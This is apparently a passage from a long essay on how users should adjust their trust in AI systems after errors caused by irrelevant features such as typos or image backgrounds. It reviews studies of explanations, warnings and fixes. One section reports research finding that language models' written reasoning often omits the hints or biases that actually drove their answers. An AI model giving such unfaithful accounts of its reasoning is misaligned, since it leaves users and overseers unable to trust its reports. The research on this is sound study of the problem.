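|---|---|---|
| Sign of low ability | They learn that typos mislead accurate and inaccurate checkers equally often | Shrinks |
| Noticing | The doctor gives no verdicts | Grows |
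| Lost predictability | They learn that only misspelt names of symptoms cause trouble | Shrinks for correctly spelt messages |
| Broken expectations | They hear beforehand that some errors will have silly causes | Shrinks |
| Moral reading | They read that the makers tested spelling thoroughly and that the fault affects all patients equally | Shrinks |

Without the doctor's verdicts, people who see the advice change because of one letter will realise that one reply must be wrong, while people who see it change because of new symptoms may think both were reasonable.

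Some changes could affect more than one explanation. For example, knowing that only certain typos cause trouble makes the checker more predictable, but may also make it seem more able. The researchers should therefore measure several outcomes. They could ask participants how likely the checker is to answer new messages correctly, with and without typos, and how sure they are. Participants could also choose between the checker and a nurse for each message. If people think the error shows low ability, they should expect more mistakes even on correctly spelt messages. If they only find the checker less predictable, their estimates should stay about the same but become less certain. If they object morally, some should choose the nurse even where they expect the checker to be right.

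This design would need many participants. Suppose the typo lowers trust by an extra 0.3 standard deviations and one of the changes removes all of that extra loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 350 people in each of the twelve groups, or 4,200 in total. If the change removed only half of the extra loss, they would need about 17,000 people in total.

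## When is the extra loss of trust justified?

Whether users are right to lose extra trust depends largely on where they will use the system next. An error caused by an irrelevant feature can be strong evidence that a system will fail when conditions change, but no evidence of how it will perform in conditions where it already has a long record. Users also have to be right that the feature caused the error and that it should not matter. The second judgement can be hard, as a well-known medical case shows.

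### One app, two possible versions

Suppose a birdwatcher has a phone app that tells gulls from warblers in photographs. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it relies on the bird itself and a 10% chance that it has learned a shortcut and relies mostly on the background, labeling birds over water as gulls and birds in trees as warblers.

On the coast where she usually walks, most gulls are over water and most warblers are in trees, so either version would get 10% of her photographs wrong, though not the same ones. Of every ten errors the sound version makes, nine are ordinary ones, on blurred or distant birds, and one is because of the background. For the shortcut version, those proportions are reversed. In the city, where gulls stand on lawns and warblers turn up beside ponds, the sound version is still right 90% of the time, but the shortcut version is right only 50%, no better than guessing.

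One day on the coast, the app calls a gull in a tree a warbler. She crops out the tree, tries again, and the app says "gull". If she concludes that the background caused the error, Bayes' rule gives

chance of the shortcut version = (0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 50%

and the accuracy she should expect in the city is the average of the two versions, weighted by their chances:

expected accuracy in the city = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

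| Errors she has seen | Chance of the shortcut version | Expected accuracy on the coast | Expected accuracy in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% | 86% |
| One ordinary error | 1.2% | 90% | 89.5% |
| One background error | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| One of each | 10% | 90% | 86% |
| Two background errors | 90% | 90% | 54% |

One background error should therefore lower her estimate of the app's accuracy by 16 points in the city, without changing her estimate for the coast. An ordinary error should slightly raise her estimate for the city, because the sound version makes that kind of error. This would not hold if she were also unsure how often the app errs, since any error would then count against it. But both versions are equally accurate on the coast, so only the kind of error is evidence of which version she has. In the ability model, by contrast, a failure is evidence that the system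 is weak in general.

Her best choice also depends on the alternative. If a friend can identify 80% of her photographs wherever she takes them, the app is still the better choice on the coast after any of these errors, and deleting it would lower her accuracy there by ten percentage points. In the city, she should prefer the app before the background error, when its expected accuracy is 86%, and the friend after it, when the app's expected accuracy is 70%. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that people can trust a system in one context and not in another.

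She could also test the app before giving up on it. If it correctly identifies the first five birds she photographs in the city, the chance that she has the sound version rises from 50% to 95%, and the expected accuracy there recovers to 88%.

### Wrong blame and isolated errors

The calculation assumes that she has correctly identified the cause, which users often cannot do. Suppose she would wrongly blame the background for one in five of the app's ordinary errors. An error she blames on the background should then raise the chance that the app is the shortcut version to only 27%, and the accuracy she expects from it in the city should fall to 79%, not 70%.

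An irrelevant-feature failure may also be an isolated slip. Even in the sound version, one error in ten is a background error. If the birdwatcher had already seen nine ordinary errors, she should expect about one like the gull in the tree, and she should remain almost certain that the app is sound. A person who sees the same error first, or reads about it in the news without learning about the app's other errors, has much better reason to worry. This is a reason to look at more of the app's errors before judging it.

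Real systems, however, do not come in two known versions. An app could ignore backgrounds and still go wrong on something nobody has thought of, such as the time stamp in the corner of the picture. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, use the term "strange error" for such failures and argue that they imply risks nobody can be expected to have anticipated. A user who cannot list the ways a system might be faulty cannot give each one a probability.

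Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, replies that people make strange errors too. For example, a driver who mistakes a painted barn front for a barn makes an error that looks strange to someone who knows what the front is made of. He thinks the strangeness of an error matters less than the chance of encountering it. On this view, if an image classifier mistakes dough for a jigsaw puzzle, one of his examples, the error would matter little to anyone who never photographs dough. That seems right but incomplete, because an error nobody can explain also makes it harder to estimate how often such errors will occur.

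### Asthma and pneumonia

The birdwatcher was right that trees should not affect the name a model gives a bird. Some other users are wrong to object to a feature or to how a model uses it.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One program produced rules that people could read, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern in the records was real, though it looks absurd to a doctor because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

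Anyone who expected the rule to make the program worse at forecasting deaths would therefore have been wrong, as long as hospitals kept treating asthmatics the same way. An insurer could use such a forecast as it stands. In slides from the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls a later model with the same pattern correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

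The project was meant to guide treatment decisions. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive. Suppose, with invented figures, that 8% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% die without it. A program that puts their risk at 8% is accurate until a hospital acts on it, and then 12 more patients in every hundred die. Conditions changed for the birdwatcher because she went to the city, but here they would have changed because the hospital used the program.

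The project also had neural networks, its most accurate models. On one set of records, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The team still judged the networks too risky to use on real patients. It assumed they had learned the asthma pattern from the same records, but it could correct that, for example by retraining them without asthmatics. It worried more about patterns it could not see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could find the weight on asthma and change it.

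The networks lost a lot of trust because of a rule that a different program had learned, but that loss still looks reasonable. One dangerous pattern in the records made others more likely, and the planned use would have exposed patients to them. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death, and the researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these patterns too. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), so on these records doctors could have had a readable model without losing accuracy, whereas the team in the 1990s had to give up some accuracy for safety.

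Some of the model's other patterns would puzzle a patient more than a doctor. For example, it predicted a lower risk for people who had no result from a blood test for urea nitrogen. Staff apparently tend not to order the test for people who look healthy, so its absence is informative, but a patient might well say that a test nobody did cannot have anything to do with her lungs. The absence would stop being informative if the hospital began to test everyone.

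*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to two defenders of opaque medical algorithms, gives a hypothetical example of a similar change. An algorithm judges how serious a patient's cancer is, and when a scan is unclear it gives a graver diagnosis to people whose postcode contains a toxic factory. This is right at first, but five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. After that, its diagnoses may lead to unnecessary surgery for patients from that area. The mistake is hard to detect because once a tumour has been removed, nobody can see that it would have stayed harmless.

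A user who dismisses the postcode as irrelevant would be wrong while the factory is open, but right once the extra risk has gone. So the postcode can be informative today and still be a reason for caution about later cases.

### Is it a double standard?

Irrelevant things sway human experts too. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) cites research in which mood or hunger affected judges' decisions, although other researchers dispute the finding about hunger. If a patient abandons a symptom checker because a typo changed its advice, but stays with a doctor who is careless when hungry, she may be judging the software unfairly.

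Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make a related complaint about demands for explanations of AI decisions. People want to see an algorithm's inner workings, but they accept a few sentences of reasons from a judge or a loan officer, even though those reasons may be invented after the fact. A loan officer may prefer a well-dressed applicant without realising it, and judges seem to be about as susceptible as jurors to prejudicial news coverage. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the standard should depend on the stakes, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides. They allow an exception where AI could become much more accurate and less biased than people, since regulators might then want stricter rules to help it reach that potential.

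The Psychologist reports one research team's view that it may harm society to hold an algorithm to a stricter standard of transparency than we apply to less accurate people whom we only imagine we understand. The magazine adds that this depends on good evidence that the algorithm is more accurate.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but thinks their opacity is less dangerous than that of AI systems. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are similar across people, and we have long experience of their results. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes. His most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but he also worries that algorithms will discriminate in new ways that are harder to notice. He would apply the stricter standard to people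 too if they were as varied and unpredictable as AI systems, so he sees no double standard.

The dispute is about transparency, and neither side asks how much trust should fall after an error. Hill's argument still applies fairly well to that question. Suppose an expert birdwatcher calls the gull in the tree a warbler, and all the numbers are the same as the app's except one. We know a great deal about how people recognise birds, so we put the chance that this expert relies mostly on the background at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10. After the error, that chance is still below 1%, and the expert's expected accuracy in the city falls by less than half a point. The app's fell by 16 points after the same mistake. Someone who reacts much more strongly to the app's error is not necessarily being unfair, because experience with people had already ruled out most of the bad explanations for the expert's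 error.

The argument justifies forgiving people more readily than algorithms only where we have good reason to think people are robust to irrelevant details. Nurses cope with typos, so a nurse's mistake over a missing letter should cause little concern. Hardly anyone could say that loan officers are as unaffected by an applicant's good suit. If decades of research show that appearance affects lending decisions, an algorithm that ignores clothes deserves credit for it, and a customer who forgives the officer but not the algorithm for the same kind of bias needs another justification.

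A software error can also be evidence about more cases than a human one. A tired nurse's mistake shows little about other nurses, but everyone who uses the same version of a symptom checker faces the same faults, so its failure on one patient's typo is evidence for all of them. Zerilli and colleagues do not think an algorithm's reach sets it apart, because a supreme court's ruling also binds a whole country. Their comparison answers the point about how many people a decision affects, but not the point about evidence.

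A user may want to know the reasons for a decision even when knowing them would not change how accurate she expects the system to be. According to *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), opaque decisions can threaten people's control over their own lives whether a human or an AI makes them. This argument for requiring explanations applies equally to humans and AIs, so it doesn't depend on a double standard.

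### A good record or the right reasons

These disagreements stem from an older one about when we may believe what a source tells us. Some hold that the source needs to be right most of the time, others that it must also be right for the right reasons. Jacovi and colleagues call trust extrinsic when it rests on a system's observed behaviour and intrinsic when it rests on the system's observable reasoning.

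Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend the first answer for medicine, which they call computational reliabilism. They imagine an AI system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff who cannot follow its workings may still believe its results if it is reliable. The evidence for its reliability comes from outside the system: comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether its results depend on quirks of the model, its record of successes and failures in use, and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma think that looking inside helps less than people expect, because the program that produces the explanation is usually opaque too. A birdwatcher who distrusts her app because a second program has highlighted a tree is trusting the second program. They add that doctors and patients must still weigh what to do with a reliable result.

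Vandenburgh takes the other side, arguing that an algorithm deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time has a true belief and a fair reason for it, but does not know the time. He sees a similar problem in a model that detects COVID-19 partly from the space above a patient's shoulders, even if the model is usually right. He compares it with a court that blames a bus company for a crash merely because the company runs 80% of the buses in town. The company is probably responsible, but most people would want a witness before punishing anyone.

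He makes this precise by borrowing a condition called safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. To test the bird app, one would replace the gull in the picture with a warbler, keep the water, and check whether the app still labels the bird a gull. If it does, its answer about the original gull was correct but unsafe.

The two views differ on a shortcut version that is used only on the coast. If gulls and water always appear together there, the app's record will stay good, and a reliabilist has no reason to trust it less after learning about the shortcut. Vandenburgh would say that its users never knew what they were looking at. For someone who is only deciding whether to follow the app's next answer, the record seems to be enough, provided that conditions are stable.

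In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defines reliability as a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, which a good record alone does not establish. His example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It reached an AUC of 0.954 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggests it had found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán still argues that the network's output does not justify believing that a man is a criminal, because developers can produce high accuracy by their choice of data and settings, and no accepted science connects facial features with crime.

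Vandenburgh's condition is milder than a ban on irrelevant features, too. He describes a toy model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and is also given an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 as well. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if z is greater than 0.5. An explanation of its answer when both numbers are 1 would reasonably mention y. But the model is right in all four possible cases, so y never leads it astray. Nor does he ask a model to withstand every conceivable change or trick, since human eyesight could not pass that test. It has to cope with the changes that its users can expect to meet.

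Both sides are therefore asking much the same question about an irrelevant-feature failure, which is how the system will do on the cases it is likely to face, though they might use different evidence to answer it. Duede argues that people usually have different grounds for relying on a scientific instrument than for relying on an expert, and that the grounds for relying on deep learning can't be reduced to either. Theory explains how a thermometer works, and an expert can answer for a mistake. A user of a symptom checker has less of both to rely on, so a revealing error carries more weight than it would for a thermometer.

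Typos are part of the usual conditions for the woman with the blood clot. She has always made them and will keep making them, so the relevant record is the checker's accuracy on messages typed the way she types. If its developers measured accuracy on carefully spelt messages, their figure describes conditions different from hers, much as the coast differs from the city. Her one bad answer is then a fair reason to doubt that the figure applies to her, but it doesn't show how far off the figure is.

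## What should users be told about a model's sensitivities?

Users probably benefit most from knowing when a system is likely to fail and what they can do about it. Knowing why it fails, or how it reached an answer, often makes people trust it more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of information, such as highlighted words, so it is only a rough guide to how patients would respond if warned that typos affect a symptom checker's answers.

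### A good reason can reassure people too much

The checker's developers could tell the woman with the blood clot that language models process words in pieces, and that a missing letter can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. That would make the error less baffling but would not help her decide whether to follow the checker's advice next time.

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) studied explanations of this kind in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*. Their participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated detector. *Perfection Not Required?* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2021) reports that people who saw the automation make errors came to distrust it more, unless they were told why it might err. But the explanation also increased trust and reliance when neither was warranted.

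Learning that the detector sometimes mistakes the shadow of a tree for a soldier makes its errors easier to forgive, but doesn't show people how much to rely on it. The detector could make this mistake in one picture in a hundred or in one in three. Weisz and colleagues also cite a study by Ehrlich and others, in which people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation if it came with a good reason.

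It would be more useful to know when the detector fails, for example that it does so mainly in pictures with long shadows.

### Do explanations reveal irrelevant features?

Developers cannot warn users about a sensitivity that nobody has found. Explanations may help people find one, though the wolf classifier study is limited evidence for this. Nearly all the students who saw what had influenced the classifier mentioned the snow, but snow is easy to see in a photograph, and many of the students had already suspected it.

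In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case in which the user does not know what to look for. They trained image models to depend on features they had planted, then checked whether three kinds of explanation would reveal this: marking the influential parts of an image, measuring the influence of a chosen concept, and listing the training images that had mattered most. All three were ineffective, especially for features that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to a planted feature when the model did not use it.

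A marked region shows where a model responded but not which property of the region mattered. If the marks fall on a dog's fur, the model may have used the fur's colour, its texture or the sharpness of the picture. A user who sees marks in a sensible place may therefore wrongly conclude that the model used nothing irrelevant.

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it describes what influenced the output. For the wolf classifier, an explanation that pointed to the snow was faithful, even though snow seems like a bad way to recognise a wolf. One that pointed to the ears would have been plausible but unfaithful. The bail study's misleading lists of rules showed that an explanation can also have high fidelity without being faithful.

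A language model's explanation of its reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". Few people would consider the position of earlier answers relevant to a new question, but it biased the models' answers. Their step-by-step explanations did not mention it and often justified a wrong answer on other grounds. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested later models by slipping hints into the questions. The rate at which models mentioned the hints they had used in their written reasoning was often below 20%.

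Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both tests. Still, a patient who wants to know whether a typo affected the checker's advice can test this better by resending the message with the correct spelling, preferably several times, than by asking the checker.

### Explanations that persuade

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how explanations affect people who cannot check an answer themselves. The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about a problem but could rarely solve it. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, of which four were right and four were wrong. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

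The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw a different explanation: R1's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards. The last column of the table shows how often participants said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

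| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 percentage points. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so both this increase and the 7-point drop after two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance. The summary also moved both figures in the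 right direction, though by less.

The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% in the group that saw a one-sided argument and 40.9% in the group that saw a two-sided one. Explanations did not make people worse judges overall, but people who saw none were barely better than chance.

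The ratings of helpfulness are a stronger reason for concern. Participants rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how R1 had worked, even though a different model wrote it without access to that information. They gave R1's own reasoning text the lowest rating. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found that text helpful and 36% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%).

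A developer who chooses explanations by how helpful users find them will therefore tend to choose plausible ones. Those explanations could leave out features that influence the model but that users consider irrelevant, because mentioning them makes an explanation sound less sensible.

Two-sided arguments could still be useful in a symptom checker. If the advice to rest had come with a reason against it, namely that a swollen calf after a long flight can mean a blood clot, the woman might have called a doctor without learning about the typo. But the same typo could make the checker leave out that reason.

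### Highlighted features and similar cases

Users have to compare what an explanation shows with their own ideas about the task. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they did this. Half used details such as age, occupation and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The others guessed a person's profession from an online biography.

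Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's predictions, 6 of which were wrong. For half of the 16 cases, a bar chart or coloured words showed which features had influenced the prediction. For the other half, participants saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

The charts and coloured words did not improve participants' decisions and led them to follow more wrong predictions. With the similar cases, participants followed fewer wrong predictions, and they and the AI together did better than either did alone.

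Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition that led people to overrule the AI. The first was a strong sense of the right answer. One participant, for example, knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored a prediction to the contrary. The second was about which features should matter, and people objected when the explanation didn't match their ideas. The third was about the AI's limitations, for example when the screen showed that the AI had been wrong about a similar case.

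Coloured words seemed to interfere with the first kind. One participant said the display encouraged them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more of the text. People also sometimes changed their ideas about features to fit the explanation. When the AI predicted "professor" and highlighted medical words, one participant decided the person could be a professor of medicine and accepted the prediction. Participants in the loan study reasoned in much the same way about applicants' universities.

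A symptom checker could show the patient similar earlier messages, along with the advice it gave and what a doctor later found. If one described a sore calf that turned out to be a blood clot, the patient would have a reason to doubt the advice to rest, whatever led the checker to give it. But a typo could also affect which messages the checker retrieves. In the biography task, the computer looked for similar texts by comparing their words, and a method like that would not match "swolen" with "swollen".

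The study was small, and 42% of the participants considered themselves experts in machine learning. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples improved appropriate reliance less than highlighted features did. The two studies used different kinds of examples, so neither shows which form of explanation is better.

### What would have changed the answer?

The woman with the clot sent her message again with the correct spelling and got a different answer. This gave her what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Most methods for generating these explanations give one alternative, such as "with a floor area of 95 square metres, the predicted price would have been above $400,000". Newer methods can give a range, such as 92 to 110 square metres.

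Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with help from an AI and received single alternatives, ranges, scores for the importance of each feature, or no explanation. The experiment had three parts, which tested different things:

- First, participants saw the AI's prediction and estimated the true price. Those who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than those without explanations. The other two kinds of explanation did not have a significant effect.
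- Next, participants saw only the details of a house and estimated both its price and what the AI would predict. No group did significantly better than the others at either.
- Finally, they chose whether to use the AI's prediction or their own. People who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than people without explanations, but only when they had all ten details of the house. When three were missing, the groups did not differ significantly.

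The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another in the first part, so Röber and colleagues go further than their results when they call ranges superior to the other two. The second part matters more for disclosure, because someone who understands a model's sensitivities should be able to predict what it will do with a new case. None of the explanations clearly helped people do that.

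Relying more on the AI probably helped people in this experiment, since they tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates. The increased reliance does not show that the ranges helped them recognise when the AI was wrong.

Ranges work better for numbers, such as a patient's temperature, than for spelling. But a warning about typos can, like a range, tell people which changes make no difference. A patient who learns that typos affect the advice only when they are in the symptoms can stop worrying about typos elsewhere in the message.

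### Describing where the system fails

Developers can tell users which kinds of cases a system handles badly, instead of explaining its individual answers. They can find these cases by grouping the system's errors or by training a simple second model to predict the errors. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions with 225 participants. The tasks were to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images and identify birds.

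The descriptions could make people and the AI more accurate together because they helped people notice the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate. A warning about a weakness therefore need not reduce trust in everything the AI does, because it can also show people where the AI is unlikely to fail.

Developers can also mark possible errors within an answer. Weisz and colleagues showed 11 software engineers a program that translated code between programming languages and highlighted in red the parts it was least confident about. Several found real errors in the translation. The engineers were concerned about its quality, but less so because they would review and test the code before using it. Patients rarely have an equivalent safeguard, so a warning to them should include a way to check the advice. Highlighting low confidence can also miss irrelevant-feature failures,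 because a model can be very confident in an answer that depends on a shortcut.

Some descriptions will be more useful to people than others. Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict what an algorithm will do only if the idea behind it is available (people readily recognise it), compact (they can treat it as a single idea) and aligned (they and the algorithm apply it in the same way).

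They tested this with 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Participants saw a feed of political posts in the order an algorithm had chosen, without any description of how it worked. They then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Their predictions were most accurate for algorithms that met all three conditions, including complex ones built on language models. When an algorithm failed any condition, predictions were close to chance, even for some very simple algorithms that only counted certain words.

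The participants learned from examples, so the experiment did not test written warnings. But the same three conditions suggest which sensitivities a short warning could convey:

| Possible warning about the symptom checker | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| "It makes more mistakes when you misspell a symptom." | None, since most people know what a misspelt symptom is and would agree with the checker about which words count |
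| "It makes more mistakes with words that split into rare tokens." | Most patients do not know what tokens are, so the idea is not available |
| "It makes more mistakes with typos in short messages, extra spaces in long ones and capital letters in the names of medicines." | The warning combines several unrelated ideas, so it is not compact |
| "It makes more mistakes when your language is dramatic." | A patient in severe pain may think her description is plain, so the idea may not be aligned |

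If a developer cannot describe a sensitivity in a way that meets these conditions, a warning is unlikely to help users much, and the case for changing the system is stronger.

### Practice with known answers

Users can also learn about a system's weaknesses through practice. In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) had online workers practise answering questions with an AI's help. The researchers chose examples that showed where the AI was strong and weak, and the workers tried to work out when to rely on it. Those who drew the right lessons did better at the task, though more careful workers may have been better at both, which may explain part of the difference. The method also has a weakness, because some workers drew the wrong lesson from the practice.

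Practice may work partly because it gives people the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. For each result, they compared the performance of people and AI together with that of whichever did better alone:

synergy = performance together − performance of the better one alone

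Synergy is how much better the person and the AI did together than the better of the two did alone, measured in standard deviations. It averaged −0.31 when people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, so the combination did clearly worse. When people had both explanations and the right answers, it averaged 0.30, but the plausible values ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero.

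Only 10 of the 74 studies told people the right answers in any condition, and none compared people who were told with people who were not. Other differences between the studies could therefore explain the result. Berger and colleagues checked 12 other features of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. But they say only new experiments could establish the cause.

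If they are right, explanations may be especially risky in a symptom checker, because patients often never learn whether its advice was good. A man who rests for two days and recovers cannot tell whether he should have seen a doctor. The checker could instead give new users a minute of practice on cases doctors have already answered. It might show the message about the calf once with "swolen" and once with "swollen", ask the user to predict the checker's advice each time, and then show that advice and the doctor's.

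### A sample warning

Suppose the checker's developers have tested it on 200 messages, as in the earlier example, and it gives the right advice for 180. When the developers misspell one symptom in each message, the advice changes in 24 cases, becoming wrong in 19 and right in 5. The checker is now right about 166 messages, so its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 83%. Resending the messages unchanged alters the advice in 10 cases, improving it as often as worsening it. Typos in other words have no clear effect.

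They could put this warning next to the button that sends the message:

> Please check the spelling of your symptoms. In our tests, this checker gave the right advice for 90 in 100 messages with correct spelling, and for 83 in 100 when one symptom was misspelt. Typos in other words made no clear difference. If you find a mistake after sending your message, correct it and send the message again. If the checker tells you to rest but you feel worse or are worried, call a nurse.

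The warning names a feature that patients can recognise and change. It also gives the size of the effect, because "typos may affect your advice" could mean anything from one message in a thousand to one in two. The two accuracy figures are easier to understand than a flip rate (how often typos change the advice), which patients could use only if they knew how often the advice changes by chance. The figures also show that the checker gets one message in ten wrong even when the spelling is correct.

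The third sentence limits the damage to trust. Without it, a patient could reasonably suspect that extra spaces or a "thank you" matter too. The last sentence gives her something to do even if she doesn't notice her typo, which she probably won't, since people usually correct the spelling mistakes they notice.

The warning doesn't explain why typos cause errors. An explanation would make the warning longer without helping anyone decide what to do, and it might reassure people too much, as the explanation of the detector's errors did. The developers could put it on a separate page for any users who are interested.

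A patient who is told before her first message that spelling can affect a symptom checker's answers is better off than one who gets an apology after a bad answer. Making the checker seem less like a nurse might also lower unrealistic expectations, but it wouldn't tell patients that spelling matters.

The developers should test the wording before they use it. If it works, patients should correct the spelling of more symptoms and be more cautious about advice on messages with a misspelt symptom, but not about other advice. Asking patients only whether they trust the checker could not detect this, because trust could rise in some cases and fall in others without changing the average rating.

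### Warning people or fixing the problem

Developers can often reduce a sensitivity instead of warning people about it. With typos, they could correct the spelling before the message reaches the model, or train the model on misspelt copies of messages until it gives the same advice for the copies as for the originals. This is usually better than a warning, which leaves patients to check their own spelling. Most of that work falls to those who find spelling hardest, such as people writing in a second language.

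Fixes have risks too. A spelling corrector might change the name of an unfamiliar medicine into that of a common one, or tidy up a garbled message that was a sign of a stroke. The developers could reduce this danger by keeping the original message and checking it separately for signs of confusion. They should also repeat their tests after the change, because a fix for one sensitivity can create another.

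Warning users is not enough when a model is sensitive to a prohibited feature. If the checker gives less urgent advice to people in poor districts, telling them so does not make the advice fair, and they cannot correct a postcode as they would a typo. Removing the feature is not always enough either, because other information in the message may reveal much the same thing. Until the developers solve the problem, they may have to stop using the checker for the affected decisions.

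Warnings can also lead people to give up on a system that would still have helped them. Suppose 1,000 patients use the checker, 200 of them misspell a symptom, and the warning leads half of those 200 to correct it. The checker is right 90% of the time when symptoms are spelled correctly and 83% of the time when they aren't. Patients who give up on it rely on their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time.

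| What the developers do | Patients who give up on the checker | Right decisions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 886 |
| Show the warning | None | 893 |
| Show the warning | 10% | 874 |
| Correct 90% of the misspelt symptoms automatically | None | 899 |

The warning adds seven right decisions if everyone keeps using the checker. But people who stop using it are less likely to make the right decision, so the benefit disappears if about 4% of patients stop. The result depends heavily on what those patients do instead. If they called a nurse who was right 95% of the time, their leaving would increase the number of right decisions, but if 10% left, there would be 100 extra calls for every 1,000 patients.

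The figures are a better argument for fixing the sensitivity where possible and keeping any warning narrow than for saying nothing. Patients can discover the problem themselves, as the woman with the clot did, and those who learn that the company knew about it may question its honesty as well as the checker's competence. Patients also have an interest in knowing about a weakness that affects their health, even if some will overreact.

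The checker could do this by repeating the woman's test. It could correct the spelling of each message, compare the advice for the two versions, and show a warning only if the advice differs. At the flip rate in the example, about 24 of the 1,000 patients would see the warning, and for about 10 of those the difference would be due to chance. The warning could include both pieces of advice and an instruction to follow the more urgent one until a nurse has looked at the message.
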